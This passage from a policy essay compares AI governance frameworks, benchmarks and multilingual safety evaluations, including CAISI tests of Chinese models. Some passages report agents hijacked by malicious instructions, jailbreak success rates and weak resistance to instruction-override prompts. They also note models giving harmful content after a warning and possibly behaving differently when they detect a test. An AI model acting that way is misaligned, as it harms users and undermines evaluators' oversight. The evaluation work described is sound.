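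AI Verify covers such differences elsewhere. Process 7.1.1 has the system's owner choose a fairness metric and measure the gap in error rates between groups, and process 7.5.1 lists a dozen metrics to choose from. The 2025 crosswalk omits both. AI Verify labels them as processes for "traditional AI", but that may not explain their omission from a table about generative AI, because the table includes other fairness processes with the same label and the NIST action explicitly covers business decisions that rely on generative AI. The table has no column for reasons, so a reader can't tell whether the omission was an oversight or a considered judgment.

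Singapore's AI Verify toolkit, like the NIST framework, sets no thresholds. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* (2023) describes it as having "no pass or fail". Two suppliers can therefore complete the same process with very different scores, and the crosswalk will match both to the same action in the NIST framework.

Some tables match little more than headings. A crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 that Microsoft supplied to NIST pairs the NIST item on retiring AI systems safely with the heading "AI system operation and monitoring". That heading is a reasonable place to start reading, but the match doesn't prove that a company with a monitoring procedure also has a plan for shutting a system down.

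### What a better table would record

NIST's cybersecurity staff have thought about this problem more carefully than the AI crosswalks suggest. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) explains that a plain crosswalk shows only that two concepts are related. It advises mappers to write down who will use the table and why, and it defines several more detailed kinds of mapping.

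One of these borrows from set theory and has the mapper label each pair as equal, subset, superset, intersecting or unrelated, and record whether the judgment rests on the wording, the meaning or the practical result. The fairness row above would be labeled intersecting, because both items include red-teaming, but only NIST's includes parity metrics and only Singapore's specifies who decides whether a score is acceptable.

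Such labels would show when evidence for one requirement also counts as evidence for another. If one requirement includes all of another and more, a supplier that meets the first also meets the second, but not necessarily the reverse. For example, a system that keeps its error rate under a limit in every age group also keeps it under that limit for all patients pooled. When two requirements only overlap, evidence for one covers part of the other, and someone has to test the rest. Labelling takes time and opens the mapper's judgments to dispute, which may be why the AI tables leave the labels out.

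Labels can't fix a mismatch in what the frameworks govern. Dhiman (2026) argues in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that crosswalks between ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act hide such mismatches. A triage supplier could satisfy the ISO standard with an exemplary company-wide data policy and still breach Article 10 of the Act by training one product on data with too few older patients.

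Judgments about risk can also conflict without anyone being mistaken. A credit-scoring system is high-risk under the Act because its use is on a list. An assessor following the NIST framework might measure the remaining risk at one bank and find it modest. Dhiman wants firms to record both judgments, so that a favourable measurement never leads them to overlook a legal duty.

Dhiman still thinks translation is worthwhile, and proposes a single register that links each control to every clause it serves and to its evidence. For a system that sorts medical scans by urgency, one risk assessment could serve Article 9 of the Act, two functions of the NIST framework and the ISO impact assessment. Nobody has yet measured how much work this saves suppliers on a real set of products, but a saving is plausible because much of the documentation overlaps. The register would not help a hospital compare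 two suppliers, though, because each supplier's register would cover only its own measures.

### Mutual recognition

A crosswalk has no legal force. Under a mutual recognition agreement, by contrast, one government accepts assessments made in another's territory, which can mean two different things.

Usually a government accepts only the other country's assessment of a product. A laboratory in the exporting country tests the product against the importing country's rules, and the importing country does not repeat the tests. The EU and the United States have a similar arrangement for medicines, in which each relies on the other's factory inspections but keeps its own rules on which medicines may be sold. Much more rarely, a government accepts the other country's rules as good enough. Australia and New Zealand do this for most goods, so a product that can legally be sold in one country can generally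 be sold in the other, even if the standards differ.

Accepting foreign rules as equivalent does more for trade than accepting foreign test results, but it does less to help buyers compare systems. If a foreign laboratory tests a triage system against the buyer's own national rules, the hospital can compare the results with those of a domestic system. If the government instead declares the foreign rules equivalent, the hospital may buy either system, but it still has an accuracy figure for one and a false positive rate for the other.

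The AI Act provides only for accepting assessments by bodies outside the EU. Article 39 allows these bodies to do the work of European ones if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet the same requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The Act's preamble encourages the Commission to pursue such agreements. No such agreement appears to cover the Act's requirements yet, and there is little urgency because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

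Even a generous agreement to recognise other countries' assessments would have limited reach. For most of the uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system, so there is no outside body whose work another government could recognise. Some biometric systems and many products containing AI, such as medical devices, do need an outside assessment. But a laboratory testing one of these, whether in Toronto or Munich, would need to know what accuracy counts as "appropriate", and it cannot know that until the European standards are finished.

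### Equivalence between products

Another approach is to compare the products rather than the standards they were built to. If two products are similar enough, evidence about one can also count as evidence about the other. Medicine has long worked this way. Ferrario notes that EU law excuses the maker of a medicine from repeating toxicological tests and clinical trials if it can prove that the medicine is "essentially similar" to an authorised one.

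The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a comparable rule. A manufacturer may use clinical data from another device if it shows that the two are similar in three respects:

- **Technical:** design, conditions of use and principles of operation, including any software algorithms
- **Biological:** the materials that touch the patient's body, which rarely matters for software
- **Clinical:** the medical purpose, the kind of patient and the kind of user

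The manufacturer must justify the claim scientifically and have adequate access to the other device's data. For implants and devices in the highest risk class, the regulation as adopted in 2017 also generally requires a manufacturer relying on a competitor's device to have a contract that gives it full and continuing access to the competitor's technical documentation.

The rule is harder to apply to AI than it looks. Suppose two triage systems use the same type of neural network for the same kind of patient, but one supplier trained its network on data from a city with many young families and the other on data from a retirement region. Despite their similar design and shared purpose, the systems may make very different errors among older patients, which are the errors the hospital cares about.

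Ferrario also objects that words such as "similar" leave much to the assessor's judgment, and that the rules compare whole products when the AI may be only one component. Two bedside monitors could count as equivalent even though different models trigger their alarms. Conversely, developers build the same open-source model into products that have nothing else in common.

### The "similarly safe or safer model" test

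The EU applies a version of this idea to AI. In July 2025 it published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models and what it calls systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. A developer can save some work on a given risk by showing that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

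The reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the code appeared, or it has gone through the code's full risk assessment and the outcome was that its risks are acceptable.
2. The provider knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the provider's own models.
3. There is no other reasonable ground to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

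The new model then has to meet three of its own:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. These benchmarks measure abilities that could do harm, so a lower score is safer.
3. The provider knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk.

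A provider that satisfies all six conditions may release the model without having independent outside evaluators test it for that risk. It also need not give such evaluators free access to the model after release or publish a summary of its safety report. It still has to identify and analyse the risk itself. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

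This is the most exact equivalence rule for AI so far, and it sensibly treats each risk separately. If a new model is no better than its predecessor at biology but much better at hacking, the exemption covers only biology. The rule only requires the new model to be no more dangerous than the old one, which avoids having to prove that the two are the same. It mostly helps smaller or cheaper versions of existing models, because a model that advances the state of the art will usually score higher on some of the benchmarks.

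The first condition is the weak point, because a model can serve as a reference on the grounds that it was already on the market, even if nobody ever fully assessed it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem. Developers often compare an AI system with an existing human or automated one that nobody formally certified, and then argue that the new system is no worse. Unless the old system was safe, this doesn't show that the new one is. The third condition excludes reference models with known problems, but not those with problems that nobody has looked for.

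The code was probably right to allow older models anyway. Without them, no reference model would have existed on the day the code took effect. The allowance will also matter less as fully assessed models replace the older ones.

### Errors add up along the chain

Translation works best in a single step, but in practice it often takes more. Linking every pair of twelve frameworks directly would take 66 tables. Mapping the others to one central framework takes only 11, and NIST's list has grown into roughly this arrangement. But a company translating from the Korean guidebook to AI Verify then has to go through the NIST framework and rely on two tables that different people made for different purposes.

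If nine matches in ten are sound at each step in a chain of mappings, and the errors are independent, about 81% remain sound after two steps and 73% after three. Even sound matches may not carry over, because two requirements can each overlap with a third without having anything in common. For example, a rule on testing chatbots for insults and a rule on equal error rates both overlap with NIST's broad fairness action, but a supplier that followed the first would have done nothing to meet the second. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that one concept supports a second in the same way that the second supports a third. Only the stricter labels, "equal" and "subset", still hold across a chain.

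Going from one published table to another can miss a match between two standards. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches the ISO/IEC 42001 controls on AI policy to item 12.7 of AI Verify, but the 2023 table between AI Verify and the NIST framework includes items 12.1 to 12.6 and not 12.7. Anyone who followed the two tables from ISO to NIST would conclude that the NIST framework has no counterpart to an AI policy, even though its first category is about policies.

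Revisions cause a less visible kind of error. The 2024 table matches ISO's controls on roles and the reporting of concerns to several AI Verify items, including 9.3 and 9.4. In the version of AI Verify that the 2025 table uses, 9.3 covers choosing suppliers, 9.4 covers retiring systems, and roles and responsibilities are under 9.5. The entire twelfth heading is gone. A compliance officer who used the 2024 table with the newer version to look up "AI roles and responsibilities" could end up at the item on retiring systems.

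If each new model becomes the reference for the next, negligible differences can add up, just as small updates do, until the latest model is no longer equivalent to the first. Comparing every new model with one fixed reference would prevent this for as long as that reference remained relevant.

### A rival's evidence is out of reach

Translations that prove more need more evidence. Anyone can make a crosswalk from two public documents, but showing that two products are equivalent requires test data, design details and failure records, which companies rarely give to competitors. The medical-device rule and the Code of Practice both make access to such evidence a condition. Under the Code, providers are assumed to have sufficient knowledge only of their own models, so the easiest comparison is between a company's new model and its old one.

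The third hospital, which has to choose between two suppliers, therefore gets little help from either rule. Neither supplier has much reason to prove its product equivalent to the other's, and neither could do so without the other's files. A competitor with downloadable weights is a partial exception, since anyone can run benchmarks on its model, but the weights don't reveal how the company trained it or which safeguards it uses in its own service.

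Many suppliers do not have full evidence about their own products. An AI agent that books appointments or screens job applicants usually runs on another company's general-purpose model. Nannini and colleagues explain that the AI Act treats the model and the agent as separate objects with separate duties, often held by different firms. Lee and colleagues add that the model's owner may update it without notice, so an agent could change within days of its supplier proving it equivalent to another product.

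An oversight body is better placed than a competitor to compare two companies' systems, because it can see both companies' safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of verified safety cases, which would let oversight bodies compare systems without either company seeing the other's secrets. But the safety cases would need a common vocabulary. Lee and colleagues point out that two teams may mean substantially different things by a "robustness claim".

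### Shared reporting formats

Defenders of translation can answer both difficulties with a shared reporting format. If every developer describes its practices in the same format, each translates only once, and no chain of translations can build up. Publishing the reports also gives competitors and buyers some of the evidence they lack.

The G7 countries have tried this. In 2023 their Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a reporting framework to go with it. Developers answer the same questions in seven sections, which include risk evaluation, information security, incident management and ways of marking AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers.

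It analysed the first 20 submissions in September 2025. Large technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for assessing risks to society as a whole. Watermarks and other tools for tracing AI-generated content were still uncommon outside some of the large firms. These comparisons between organisations in different countries and sectors would have been hard to make if each report had used a different format.

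These comparisons, however, cover what companies do, not how well their systems perform. Developers answer in their own words and choose their own measures. If one reports that it tests for bias by red-teaming and another that it compares error rates, a reader learns that both test for bias. The crosswalk row on fairness showed roughly the same thing, although here the reader can also see the two methods side by side. The format is also voluntary, so companies with weak practices can choose not to use it.

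A more exact translation would be more useful. Suppose every triage supplier had to report the share of urgent patients its system missed in each age group, the number of patients tested and how the testers decided who was urgent. If the reported share was 7%, an authority that tolerated 5% would reject the system and one that tolerated 10% would accept it. Each country would keep its own threshold, but they would have to agree on the measure and the test procedure. That is much less than a common specification, but much more than any of the crosswalks contains.

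## The case for common tests

A hospital can compare two triage systems built to different specifications by testing both on the same patients. Suppose it uses the records of 1,000 past patients, of whom 100 were urgent. The first system gives low priority to 8 urgent patients and high priority to 92 non-urgent ones, so it is right 90% of the time, as its contract requires. The second gives low priority to 20 urgent patients and high priority to 54 non-urgent ones, or 6% of the non-urgent group. Choosing the second system would mean 38 fewer false alarms per 1,000 patients but 12 more missed emergencies. The hospital still has to decide whether that is a good trade, but it can compare the two systems without either supplier rewriting its specification.

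Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that people can trust an AI system if they can run it whenever they like and watch what it does. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines on the same basis, without knowing how they work. In Shen's view, understanding a system's inner workings is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust.

Shen gives a contract three parts. A data distribution describes the cases the system will face. A set of tasks computes something from the system's behaviour on those cases, such as its error rate. A success function *S* then turns the results into 1 if the system kept the contract and 0 if it did not. The system's trustworthiness is the probability that it will succeed, given all the evidence *B* about its behaviour so far:

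*P*(*S* = 1 | *B*)

The formula doesn't depend on how a supplier worded its documents. But someone has to choose all three parts of the formula, and the two hospitals disagreed about these choices. A test is itself a specification, written at the most detailed of the five levels, so people who turn to common tests because they can't agree on a specification will still have to agree on one.

The buyer in the example could make the choices alone because it had its own patients. Shen calls this estimation because the tester has samples of the cases the contract covers. Someone writing a test for a whole market rarely has such samples and must infer from substitute data how a system will behave elsewhere. Public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, mostly provide this weaker evidence.

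### Benchmarks for the AI Act

*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) attempts to supply the tests that the EU's AI Act leaves out. It interprets the Act's requirements for large language models and restates them as technical requirements that current research can address. It then collects existing benchmarks for those requirements and reports the results of running them on 12 popular models.

The COMPL-AI suite has about 27 benchmarks, according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), and is organized around the seven requirements of the 2019 European guidelines. Under robustness, for example, it includes reading questions with small changes that alter the right answer, and a test of whether a model follows the rules in its instructions. None of the 12 models tested fully complied with the EU AI Act under COMPL-AI's interpretation.

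The Act names no benchmarks and sets no pass marks, so the models fell short of one research group's interpretation, and an authority might interpret the Act differently. In addition, the requirements for high-risk systems apply to a system with a stated purpose, whereas COMPL-AI tested general models. A triage assistant and a poetry generator built on the same model would have the same COMPL-AI scores, though only the triage assistant would be high-risk.

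The suite also has no technical tests under human agency. The developers could hardly have avoided this gap, because Article 14 requires people who can override the system, and no benchmark can show whether a hospital has a nurse with the time and authority to do so. Some of the technical requirements have no benchmark either. The developers criticise the available benchmarks as well as the models, and suggest providers might be able to demonstrate more compliance by giving regulators information they now keep private.

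Still, COMPL-AI scores 12 models on the same scale, which none of the crosswalks could do. Because the suite is open source, a reader who rejects part of the interpretation can drop the benchmarks based on that part and compare the models on the rest.

### Grades against a reference system

Nobody knows what share of unsafe answers is acceptable in a chatbot. MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, largely avoids the question by grading systems against a reference system. *AILuminate* (2025) describes version 1.0 of the group's safety benchmark, which covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, privacy breaches, intellectual property violations, and specialised advice on matters such as health and money. Testers give a chatbot prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers, and software judges each response. The chatbot then gets one of five grades, from "Poor" to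 "Excellent", based mainly on how often its answers are unsafe compared with the reference system's.

A relative grade is easy to understand, but it changes with the reference. A product that answers 2% of the prompts unsafely looks good against a reference system that answers 4% unsafely. If MLCommons later adopted a reference system with a rate of 1%, the same unchanged product would look poor. The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test depends on its reference model in the same way. Grades against one fixed reference still let a buyer rank several products.

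The choice of hazards limits what the buyer learns. Bias is not one of the 12, and *AILuminate* discusses it as an additional hazard. A hospital worried about errors affecting older patients would learn nothing about those errors from an "Excellent" rating. The benchmark also uses single prompts, so it cannot show whether a system becomes less careful over a long conversation.

MLCommons began with English and planned to add other languages. A translated test raises its own problem, which the American government's evaluations of Chinese models illustrate.

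### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks. CAISI counted lower ability, higher cost and three kinds of behaviour against a model.

| What counted against a model | Result |
|---|---|
| As an agent, following malicious instructions that divert it from the user's task | DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely to do this than the American frontier models |
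| Answering openly malicious requests when the tester uses a common trick to get round its safeguards | 94% of requests for DeepSeek's most secure model, 8% for the American models |
| Repeating inaccurate and misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party | DeepSeek's models did this four times as often as the American ones |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), a full assessment of a later Chinese model, gives a more mixed picture. It reports that none of the publicly available attacks hijacked the model, and that the model refused most of 30 malicious requests about hacking. But the model refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on real software flaws. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

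A single word such as "safe" or "unsafe" can't sum up these results, and some of the samples are small. If a model answered 3 of the 30 hacking requests, its measured rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 27%.

Few people would dispute that an agent should not send phishing emails when a stranger tells it to. There is less agreement that repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives is a failing, because China's national standard counts harming the national image as one. A sentence about Taiwan that satisfies the Chinese standard could lose a point on an American test. A common test of political answers can rank systems only for people who accept the tester's answer key.

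CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation used a set of 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security technology site. CAISI later expanded the set to test Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of party talking points that a model agrees with. This score measures inaccuracy only to the extent that the talking points are inaccurate. CAISI also warns that its new scores are not directly comparable with those from the DeepSeek report. Improving a test can therefore prevent comparison with earlier results, even when one agency controls both versions.

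American models have a similar failing, which the CAISI score doesn't measure separately. Fortune (2026) describes a report by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Researchers gave the same political prompts to ten commercial models from American and Chinese companies. The prompts were about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. American models sometimes behaved as if those countries' restrictions applied to users elsewhere.

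### How the setup changes the score

Two testers can use the same benchmark and still treat a model differently. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, but tested the American ones through their developers' online services. In the safety tests, the American models had all their publicly available safeguards, including separate filters around the model. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service, and it warns that results there might differ. The comparison is therefore fair for a company that plans to download GLM-5.2 and run it without extra filters, but less informative for one that would use Z.ai's service.

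Small choices in test setup also affect measured ability. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 software flaws, CAISI's July assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published two weeks after that assessment was finished, reports 24% for the same model on the same benchmark. Differences in setup presumably explain the gap. Kimi K3 scored 32%, so the gap doesn't change which model scored higher, but if a rule set a threshold of 22%, GLM-5.2 would be below it in the first assessment and above it in the second.

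The choice of benchmarks can matter more than either. DeepSeek's own results for its V4 Pro model suggested that it was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's suite it performed like a model released eight months earlier. There are good reasons to prefer CAISI's estimate. CAISI (2026) committed to its suite before seeing the results, and some of the benchmarks were private, so developers could not have trained on those questions. But outsiders cannot check a private test for mistakes, and if it is published so that they can, its questions may end up in the next model's training data.

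The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is a strong example of common testing. The British and American institutes agreed on the tasks and published one set of results. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. Every model faces the same steps, and evaluators can count how many it completes without settling a moral question.

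Agreement is harder when the tester has a stake in the result. When the DeepSeek evaluation came out, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it showed that "American AI dominates". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a congressman who hoped it would build support for banning DeepSeek on government devices. CAISI has since changed its name, and its tasks now include working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. None of this makes CAISI's measurements wrong, and the GLM-5.2 assessment contains several results that favour a Chinese company. But CAISI's stake in the results gives other governments a reason to want a test that they have helped to write.

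### When equal scores mean different things

CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking political questions in four languages. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. A tester who used only English would have missed most of the effect. Calling the model nearly four times as compliant in Chinese as in English assumes that the questions in both languages are equally likely to provoke a partisan answer.

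This assumption would be justified if the test had what psychologists call measurement invariance, that is, if equal scores meant the same thing in different groups or languages. A test can lose this property in translation. Suppose a safety test contains 100 harmful requests in English, and translation garbles 20 of them so badly that no model can tell what the user wants. The rambling replies to those 20 count as safe because they help nobody do anything. A model that gives 10 unsafe answers in each language then scores 90 on both versions, even though only 80 of the translated requests were understandable.

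The model gave unsafe answers to 10 of 100 requests in English (10%) and to 10 of the 80 requests it could understand in the other language (12.5%). It scored 90 in both languages, but it is less safe in the other language. A model that was equally safe in both, with a rate of 10%, would score 90 in English and about 92 in the other language.

The formal definition, which *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) takes from the psychometrician William Meredith, is

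*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

Here *X* is the score, *ξ* is the underlying trait, such as safety, *y* is a level of that trait, *g* is the group or language and *F* is the distribution of scores. The equation requires that, at any given true level of the trait, scores have the same distribution in every group or language. Comparing scores between groups is not valid without this.

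Weaker forms of invariance allow some comparisons. Suppose a translation makes a test 8 points harder for every model. One model scores 90 in English and 82 in Swahili, and another scores 80 and 72. The first is 10 points ahead in both languages, so a Kenyan buyer can safely prefer it. But the buyer can't conclude from its lower Swahili score that it is worse in Swahili than in English, because the harder test accounts for the whole gap.

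Translation rarely shifts every question by the same amount, as Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, found. They ran about 100 language models on two translated benchmarks. One contains 250 school mathematics problems in each of 11 languages, and the other contains 400 questions on subjects from business to medicine in each of seven. They then fitted a simple model, also the basis of CAISI's overall capability ratings, in which the chance of a correct answer is

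*p* = σ(*θ* − *b*)

where *θ* is the ability of the language model, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If ability and difficulty are equal, *p* is one half.

Dhar and colleagues tested whether *b* stays the same after translation. Models may be worse at Swahili than at English, so the researchers used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages as an anchor. This put each language on the same scale as English, which let them check whether each remaining question had become easier or harder than expected from the anchor.

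On average, 48.3% of the mathematics problems checked had shifted significantly relative to English, with a range of 34% to 63% between languages. For the general benchmark, the share averaged 31.8% but reached 69% for Swahili. Among questions that had shifted, the chance of a correct answer changed by an average of about 38 percentage points at the question's own level of difficulty. A model with an even chance of getting a question right in English might therefore nearly always get it right, or nearly always get it wrong, in Telugu.

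Model rankings were more consistent across languages. Dhar and colleagues picked half the questions by their difficulty in one language and checked how well scores on that half matched the ranking of models on the full test in another language. The median correlation was 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for the general benchmark, where 1 is a perfect match. A buyer can therefore put some trust in a translated benchmark's ranking of models within one language, but rather less in a comparison of scores between languages. However, both benchmarks test ability, and all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to safety tests or to the largest models.

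### Ten languages, two models

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes, has looked at safety directly. Its first joint exercise, in November 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls the exercise a proof of concept, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. According to a summary by Korea AISI, South Korea's safety institute, the exercise used benchmarks for arithmetic, reading and general knowledge, and showed that testing in several languages was feasible but that the institutes needed to align their methods.

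Singapore led a second, much more ambitious exercise with institutes and government offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The participants tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

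The English test set had 699 prompts, of which 400 came from AILuminate. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. The participants translated them partly with software and partly by hand, and native speakers checked the translations, although some languages got only part of the set. A third language model then judged whether each answer was acceptable. People who knew the language judged it again, and their judgment counted if they disagreed with the model.

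On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Both models were generally a little less safe outside English, though every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Mandarin and Japanese were among the languages that lagged behind, so the gap was not limited to languages with little training data. The models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of those prompts acceptably.

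In some cases, the choice of model mattered more than the language. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category. A Kenyan hospital would want to know which model did better, but Vij and colleagues anonymized the models because their main purpose was to improve the methods.

On privacy, by contrast, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. English safeguards may be weaker, since the models often gave a warning and then supplied the information anyway. But some prompts referred to people or media figures from one country, whose names can look odd in another language. The prompts may have been easier to handle safely in some languages than in others, a possible failure of measurement invariance.

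The exercise produced real examples of the garbled replies in the numerical example above. Asked in Telugu whether a man was somebody's father, a model invented a film career for him and then produced near-nonsense. The annotators introduced a "not applicable" label for such replies, because "safe" would give the model too much credit and "unsafe" would also be wrong.

### Human and automated judges

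Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most large safety tests use a language model to judge them. The joint exercise gives a rare measure of how well this works in different languages.

| Language | Share of answers on which the human and automated judges disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
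| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay | 5% or less each |

In Japanese, the rate at which the judges disagreed was larger than the gap in the models' safety between English and any other language. A tester who used only the automated judge could therefore mistake a difference in the judge's competence for a difference in the model's safety. The errors might not cancel out, because in the most common kind of disagreement, the automated judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content.

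In one prompt, a user who had a lock of a named person's hair asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and recommended consulting a lawyer. The automated judge accepted the response as factual and cautious. The human judge rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the user, despite the warnings. Some people might agree with the automated judge, but the disagreement shows how much a score can depend on who applies the criteria.

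In the Cantonese part of the exercise, a Canadian team had the prompts translated into Hong Kong Cantonese, then judged the answers by Canadian law and the culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for infringement there. Even a careful tester who gave every model the same well-translated prompt could have marked a lawful answer as a failure.

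Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation is not enough and that testers should adapt names, places and literary references to each culture. They recommend trying several judge models, with instructions in different wordings and languages, and having people judge borderline answers. They also want more human judges for each language, clearer guidance for those judges, and repeated runs. Most of their results came from one run and a small number of annotators, so differences of a few points between languages mean little.

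These recommendations are in tension. A prompt that fits Kenyan law and custom is a better test of safety in Kenya, but it is no longer the prompt a French team used. The more carefully testers adapt a common test to each place, the more work they must do to show that it is still a common test.

The institutes have since started testing AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a third round of tests, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. An agent's actions leave a record, so a tester can often check whether the agent sent a file, for example, without judging the tone of its reply. That should make scores easier to compare between languages, although the agent's instructions still need translating.

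### Testing a system in the language of its users

English test results are not enough for a system that people will use in other languages. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that safety training can be less effective outside English, particularly in languages with little training data. For a hospital, the greater danger is that the system will misjudge a patient who describes symptoms in Telugu, rather than that someone will ask about weapons in that language.

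*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models detect stigmatising language and rate the severity of depression differently in English and Chinese. The researchers wrote each case in both languages with the same content, gave a model matching instructions in each language and compared the answers. A hospital could do the same with 200 triage notes. If a system gave high priority to 60 of them in English and 48 in Chinese, at least 12 patients' priority would have depended on the language of the note. Bilingual doctors could then check those cases to find out whether the system or the translation was at fault.

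The same problem affects tests of political neutrality, which American agencies may now ask vendors to provide. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research that gave 15 models a political questionnaire in 33 languages and found that responses to the same statements differed systematically by language. Among the European languages, answers in German were more progressive, and answers in English were slightly more conservative on economic questions. A vendor could run a careful neutrality test in English without learning how its model would answer a Spanish-speaking citizen.

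### Whether the test measures the right thing

Even perfect translation would not show whether the test measures what it is named for, a property researchers call construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) gives the example of a benchmark for intelligence. A model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent if the benchmark has high construct validity, but if validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading.

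A review of 445 articles on benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences examined how researchers connect a benchmark's tasks to what it claims to measure. The reviewers warn that weak connections can lead to unsupported scientific claims and to policy without a sound basis. They found concrete good practice hard to identify, and published a checklist for designing new benchmarks.

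CAISI's biology test shows why the link matters. It measures how often a model answers sensitive questions and how much relevant detail it gives, but does not check whether the answers are correct. This is a reasonable measure of a model's willingness to help but an incomplete measure of danger, because a model that confidently gives useless instructions will look worse than one that gives fewer but accurate ones. CAISI states this limit, but a buyer who sees only a bar on a chart labelled "safeguards" could easily miss it.

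Triage has the same difficulty. Two suppliers could report that their systems scored 95% and 88% on the same medical licensing exam. The scores would be comparable, but an exam question states the relevant facts clearly, while an emergency patient may be confused, in pain or unable to speak. The system that scored 88% might well be better at noticing which facts are missing. The hospital that ran both systems on its own 1,000 patients got a less general measure of medical ability, but one more relevant to its needs.

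Even a well-designed test may not show how a model behaves in use, because a model may behave differently when it picks up signs of a test. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The same could be true of American models. In either case, a hospital can guard against this by continuing to compare the system's decisions with patients' outcomes after the system goes into use.

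## The case that standards of trustworthiness are local

A common test needs a set of correct answers, and two societies may have good reasons to choose different ones. Suppose two patients arrive at an emergency department together and the doctors can treat only one immediately. Immediate treatment would raise a 30-year-old's chance of survival by 20 percentage points and an 80-year-old's by 50. If they survive, the younger patient can expect to live another 50 years and the older patient another eight. A hospital that aims to save as many years of life as possible should treat the younger patient first, for an expected gain of 10 years against 4. A hospital that aims to save as many lives as possible should treat the older patient first. A triage system that always made the right choice in such cases by the first hospital's standard would always make the wrong one by the second's.

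Pluralists about trustworthiness think that many comparisons between societies are like this. They accept that once a society has decided which patients should go first, anyone can count how many a system sorted wrongly. But they deny that there is a neutral scale for ranking systems built for societies that make that decision differently.

### From local norms to no common scale

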